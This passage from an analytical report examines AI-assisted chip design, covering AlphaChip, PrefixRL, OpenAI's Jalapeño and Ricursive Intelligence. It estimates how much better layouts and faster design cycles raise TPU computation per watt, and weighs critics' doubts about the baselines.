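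The check is more complicated for some circuits in AI chips. These often work with rounded numbers, so the order of addition matters. If a circuit keeps only two significant digits, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 10, because it rounds 10.4 down each time, while 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 11. A redesigned circuit that adds numbers in a different order may be fine for AI but will fail a strict equivalence check. Engineers then have to decide how large a difference to accept. A multiplier that delivers its result one clock cycle earlier also needs a more complicated check, and the designers may have to adjust the circuits around it.

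Software can check a finished layout, but this takes hours for each macro placement, so AlphaChip trains on a proxy cost instead. An adder is small enough to synthesize repeatedly, so NVIDIA could reward PrefixRL directly for area and delay. This removes much of the doubt about whether the program is optimizing the right thing.

It doesn't remove the doubt over baselines. The table shows what each of the new results uses as a comparison.

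| Case | Comparison | Who measured the gain | Use in manufactured chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | Engineers' code | Google, without publishing a figure | Planned in 2025 for an upcoming TPU |
| PrefixRL's 64-bit adder | Standard design tools | NVIDIA | AI-designed circuits in Hopper GPUs |
| Jalapeño's compute units | Earlier version of the design | OpenAI | Yes, for inference only |
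| AMD's GPU blocks | AMD's optimized code | OpenAI, working with AMD | Some changes in designs sent to the factory |
| RISC-V processors | Public code | OpenAI | No |

In every case, the company that reported the gain helped measure it. An equivalence check can establish whether a new circuit is correct, but not whether someone would have found it anyway. AlphaEvolve's rewrite, for example, passed its checks but was probably redundant.

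OpenAI's results could have a milder form of this problem. Its 15% saving for the multiplier was measured after synthesis, so synthesis alone did not find that saving in the original code. But a different synthesis tool, or the same one with more effort, might have found some of it. Laying out the circuit could also change the figure, since a smaller set of gates may need longer wires. AlphaChip's critics raised the same two objections when they asked for stronger competing programs and measurements after routing.

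A fair test would give engineers and conventional optimization software the same starting code and the same amount of time as the AI. An outside group would then finish all the designs with the same tools. OpenAI's comparison of five months with a year partly meets this standard, but it is between a measured result and an estimate of what people would have done.

### Design agents and Ricursive Intelligence

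The companies that sell chip-design software now want AI agents to carry out whole sequences of design tasks. In September 2026, Synopsys announced a platform called Autopilot, which it planned to make generally available by the end of the year. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialized agents that can work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Two months after the Synopsys announcement, OpenAI announced that it would train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use professional design software. Neither announcement is evidence that these tools produce better chips.

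According to Zang and colleagues, no agent based on a language model had taken an industrial chip all the way to tape-out without human help by late 2025. Jalapeño doesn't change that, since people at OpenAI and Broadcom designed it and used AI for parts of the work. Zang and colleagues also estimate that verification, the search for errors in a design, takes more than 60% of the design cycle. Even if agents wrote all the RTL code instantly, a project that needed the same verification would still take more than 60% as long. Agents that find and fix errors could therefore save more time than agents that only write code.

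Goldie and Mirhoseini, AlphaChip's lead authors, have a more ambitious plan. Their company, Ricursive Intelligence, aims to use AI for the whole design process. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they compare this with the rise of "fabless" companies such as NVIDIA, which design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. They want to make "designless" companies possible, so that a business with enough computing to do could order its own chip without employing hundreds of designers. They expect to sell first to existing chip designers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Arm and MediaTek.

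Ricursive's main technical bet is on synthetic data. Goldie says that open-source circuits are of little interest for training, and that the company doesn't want to train on customers' confidential designs. So it plans to generate far more artificial examples than any customer could supply. The San Diego group got weaker results from pre-training on altered copies of one circuit, which suggests that a large number of examples won't be enough unless they vary in the ways real circuits do.

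Goldie and Mirhoseini cite AlphaChip's use in TPUs as evidence that their approach can work. This supports their claim that AI can contribute to a real product, but macro placement is only one step in designing a chip. To show that a company can do without a design team, Ricursive would have to deliver a working chip and disclose how much of the work its own engineers did.

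## How much a better layout speeds up AI

If everything Google has published on AlphaChip is right, its layouts gave Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, roughly 1% to 3% more computation per watt. That gain also requires AlphaChip to have laid out nearly the whole chip. Laying out chips faster could matter more than laying them out better, but mainly if the other stages of chip design speed up too.

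### The case for a feedback loop

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that chips had fuelled progress in AI and that AlphaChip "returns the favor". In IEEE Spectrum's *Google Invents AI That Learns a Key Part of Chip Design*, Goldie hoped for both "more chips in the same time period" and chips that are faster, cheaper and use less power.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have claimed much more since founding Ricursive Intelligence. In Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Goldie says a chip now takes two to three years to design, by which time AI algorithms have changed. She wants to cut this to weeks, so that AI designs better chips, the chips train better AI, and the cycle repeats. Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that more efficient chips would bring the next generation of AI sooner, because models improve as their developers use more computation.

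In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh Patel put a similar idea to the two Google colleagues. He asked why, if better AI designs better chips, the next big advance wouldn't take six months instead of two years, and the one after that three months. Dean said he was excited about speeding up chip design dramatically, but he was describing a system that automates the whole process, and AlphaChip does only one step of it.

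The sceptical essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that such loops often fade out, and lists chip design as an example. Better chips have long made design software run faster without setting off runaway progress. The essay also gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself.

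The result in that example depends on the manufacturer's size. One 100 times as big would recover the same $5 million in two months, and Google spends an enormous amount on computing, so a 3% gain can be well worth having. But it doesn't start a runaway loop unless it makes the next gain easier to find.

AlphaChip contributes little to a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips improve the AI. It fine-tunes on 16 GPUs in six hours, so a better TPU would hardly improve its layouts. Goldie attributes its progress to training on more blocks rather than to faster hardware. The extra computation from better TPUs goes mostly to other models, such as Gemini, and speeds up chip design only if those models help design chips.

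### From shorter wires to computation per watt

Google has published how much wire AlphaChip saved in its TPUs but not how much power. A circuit uses most of its switching power to charge and discharge its wires and transistors:

switching power ∝ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Shorter wires have less capacitance, so switching them takes less energy. They don't change the energy that memory blocks use internally or the current that leaks through idle transistors, so power usually falls by a smaller percentage than wirelength.

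The San Diego results give a rough idea of how much smaller. Cheng and colleagues measured both quantities on the same circuits, laid out by Cadence's CMP and by AlphaChip with Google's pre-trained network. In six of these cases, CMP's layout differed from AlphaChip's as follows.

| Circuit | Wirelength | Power | Power saved for each 1% of wire saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | −30.2% | −3.1% | 0.10% |
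| MemPool, 45 nm | −8.5% | −3.6% | 0.42% |
| Ariane, 45 nm | −18.8% | +1.9% | −0.10% |
| MemPool, 12 nm | −14.3% | −8.2% | 0.57% |
| MemPool, 7 nm | −14.5% | −4.2% | 0.29% |
| Ariane, 7 nm | −16.9% | −0.2% | 0.01% |

The first two rows give reasonable low and high estimates. The Decoder reports that AlphaChip cut wirelength by 6.2% on Trillium, which by these estimates would save 0.6% to 2.6% of the power used by the blocks AlphaChip laid out. A chip that does the same work with 2.6% less power does 2.7% more work per watt (1 / (1 − 0.026) = 1.027).

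The effect on the whole chip depends on how much of its power those blocks use. Google DeepMind says only that AlphaChip "provided more of the overall floorplan" in each generation. The next table therefore shows the effect for three assumed shares, using wirelength reductions of 3.2% for the TPU v5e and 6.2% for Trillium.

| Share of the chip's power used by AlphaChip's blocks | Extra computation per watt, TPU v5e | Extra computation per watt, Trillium |
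|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.2% to 0.7% | 0.3% to 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.3% to 1.4% | 0.6% to 2.7% |

These figures are rough. On the 45 nm Ariane, the layout with much less wire used more power. Using the ratio from the 12 nm MemPool would raise the top estimate for Trillium to 3.7%. None of these circuits is a TPU block. The two placers also put macros in different places, which can change the timing and lead the design software to choose larger or smaller cells, so some of the difference in power may come from the cells rather than the wires.

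The power figures in Google's *Nature* paper provide a check. AlphaChip's layouts of the five TPU blocks used 13.59 watts in total and the engineers' used 14.12, a saving of 3.8%. Block 2, where AlphaChip also had an unexplained advantage in area, accounted for four-fifths of that saving. The saving on the other four blocks combined was 0.9%. Two quite different methods suggest a gain of a few percent at most.

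### Compared with a new TPU

Trillium is 67% more energy-efficient than the TPU v5e, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. Without AlphaChip's 2.7%, the improvement would still have been about 63%. This calculation overstates AlphaChip's contribution to the improvement, because the v5e also had AlphaChip layouts.

The gains in other generations vary widely. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares peak computation per watt across Google's training chips. The TPU v5p improved on the v4 by only 6%, so a gain of 1% or 2% from layout would have been a noticeable part of that improvement. Ironwood improved on the v5p by a factor of 5.6, but about half of that factor came from counting calculations on 8-bit numbers, which Ironwood does twice as fast as those on 16-bit numbers. Google claims that its eighth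 generation delivers up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*).

Excluding the gain from switching to 8-bit numbers, computation per watt rose about 15-fold, or 40% a year, over the eight years from the TPU v2 to Ironwood. At that pace, a 0.6% gain takes Google about a week and a 2.7% gain takes about four weeks.

A 2% gain in computation per watt is still useful. Vahdat writes that electricity, as well as the supply of chips, now limits data centres. If so, the gain lets Google do about 2% more computing in its existing buildings. But AI wouldn't necessarily improve 2% faster. Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast that better algorithms, model designs and training data contribute as much to each new generation of models as hardware and scale do, and perhaps more.

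### Weeks of layout in years of work

Dean says it takes about 150 people some 18 months to get from deciding to build a chip to sending the design to the factory. Manufacturing takes another three to five months on the most advanced processes, because the chips have more layers of metal than older ones. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, gives about 18 months from RTL code to the first tests of the finished chip, including manufacturing. Jouppi and colleagues allow two to three years, but they also count installation in data centres.

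By Google's accounts, manual macro placement takes from several weeks to several months. Suppose AlphaChip cuts this to almost nothing.

| Time saved | Share of 22 months (design and manufacturing) | Share of 30 months (including installation) |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6% | 5% |
| Three months | 14% | 10% |

The saving in calendar time is probably smaller. Engineers lay out the blocks in parallel, so saving six weeks on each of 25 blocks brings the chip forward by six weeks at most. The chip may not be finished any sooner if the team is still looking for errors in the logic, or if a block that AlphaChip didn't lay out holds up the rest.

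Google's way of choosing layouts also casts doubt on how much time AlphaChip saved. Each block's owner made a layout too, so the engineers still did much of the work AlphaChip was supposed to save them. They may have saved some time by revising their layouts less, or by making fewer of their own for later chips. Google says AlphaChip sped up the design cycle but hasn't said by how many days.

The saving in engineers' hours is a smaller share of the total. By Dean's figures, a chip takes 150 people 18 months, or 2,700 person-months. If AlphaChip saved one engineer six weeks on each of Trillium's 25 blocks, the saving would be about 35 person-months, or 1.3% of the work. At three months per block, it would be 2.8%. The company could use those hours to finish earlier, but a team with a fixed release date might use them to improve the logic or run more tests.

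Google also works on more than one TPU at a time. The v5e, v5p and Trillium went to the factory 13 months apart, less than the 18 months Dean says it takes to design one chip. If layout took three months less, each TPU could arrive three months earlier, but the interval between TPUs would stay the same unless Google started new ones more often. With efficiency rising 40% a year, getting every chip six weeks to three months early would keep Google 4% to 9% ahead of where it would otherwise be. That is more than the gain from shorter wires, though the lead wouldn't grow from one chip to the next.

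### When faster layout helps more

Designers can also use the time they save to try more designs. Goldie says AlphaChip could produce many layouts of a block, each with a different trade-off, while engineers would have needed weeks for each one. Designers could then see how much more power a slightly faster layout would use before choosing one.

The number of designs engineers can try depends on the slowest step. In 12 weeks, an engineer who needs six weeks per layout can try two. If AlphaChip takes eight hours and the commercial software needs another 24 to evaluate the result, the engineer can try 63 in the same 12 weeks, one after another. Making AlphaChip instantaneous would raise this only to 84, because evaluation would still take a day each time.

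More attempts are most valuable when they lead to a different architecture, the choice and arrangement of a chip's calculating units and memories. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving an AI chip from a 7 nm to a 3 nm process would speed up large language models by at most 1.45 times. In the article's modelling, a specialized 12 nm design beats NVIDIA chips made on 7 nm and 5 nm processes. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that the largest gains come from designing models, software and chips together, where several twofold improvements can multiply to a gain of as much as 100 times. If faster layout helped a team find just one of those twofold improvements, it would be worth far more than all the wire AlphaChip has saved.

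A shorter design cycle would also make it easier to match chips to models. Designers now have to guess what AI will look like two to two and a half years ahead, and Dean would like to cut that to six to nine months. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in December 2017, and 15 months later it already made up 21% of the work on Google's TPUs.

Yet that example also shows that a wrong guess isn't always disastrous. Google deployed the TPU v2 before the Transformer existed, and Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood still uses the TPU v2's basic architecture, although Transformers now make up 74% of the work. This is hard to reconcile with Goldie's description of the mismatch between chips and algorithms as a "deadlock". Better forecasts might still have produced better TPUs, but Google's AI work went ahead without them.

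AlphaChip alone can't shorten the cycle much. If macro placement takes 14% of the 22 months, removing it would make the process 1.16 times as fast. To cut design from 18 months to a few weeks, Google would also have to automate logic design, verification and the rest of the layout. Manufacturing would then be the longest step, at three to five months.

### If the critics are right

The critics' results affect which method deserves credit for the gain more than they affect its size. Suppose AlphaChip's layouts were better than the engineers', but simulated annealing, an algorithm from 1983, would have done just as well. Trillium would still have its shorter wires and Google would still have its extra computation, but the gain would be evidence for automating layout rather than for using machine learning to do it.

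In the San Diego group's nine cases, layouts made by simulated annealing used between 2.2% less and 1.4% more power than those from Google's pre-trained network. If TPU blocks behave similarly, switching between the methods would change computation per watt by about 2% at most.

If the commercial placer CMP's power savings on BlackParrot and MemPool at 45 nm carried over to TPU blocks, CMP's advantage over AlphaChip would be larger than AlphaChip's advantage over the layouts by Google's engineers. That is unlikely because the engineers used commercial tools themselves, but Google has published nothing that rules it out.

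The claim that AlphaChip saves weeks is more open to doubt. Annealing finished every San Diego circuit in under 12 hours, and CMP took under two. If either would have given Google's engineers an acceptable layout, they could have saved the same weeks without AlphaChip. The human experts also finished within 12 hours, so AlphaChip could not have saved weeks on circuits like these.

The dispute matters most for forecasts. Goldie and Mirhoseini expect learned methods to keep improving as they get more data. If the wirelength reduction doubled again, to 12.4%, the same calculation would give 1.3% to 5.5% more computation per watt on a chip laid out entirely by AlphaChip. But if older programs can already match AlphaChip, its growing lead over engineers is a poor guide to what machine learning will add. The dispute doesn't affect claims that AI improves chips by rewriting their arithmetic circuits,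 because those systems do a different job and engineers can test their results separately.
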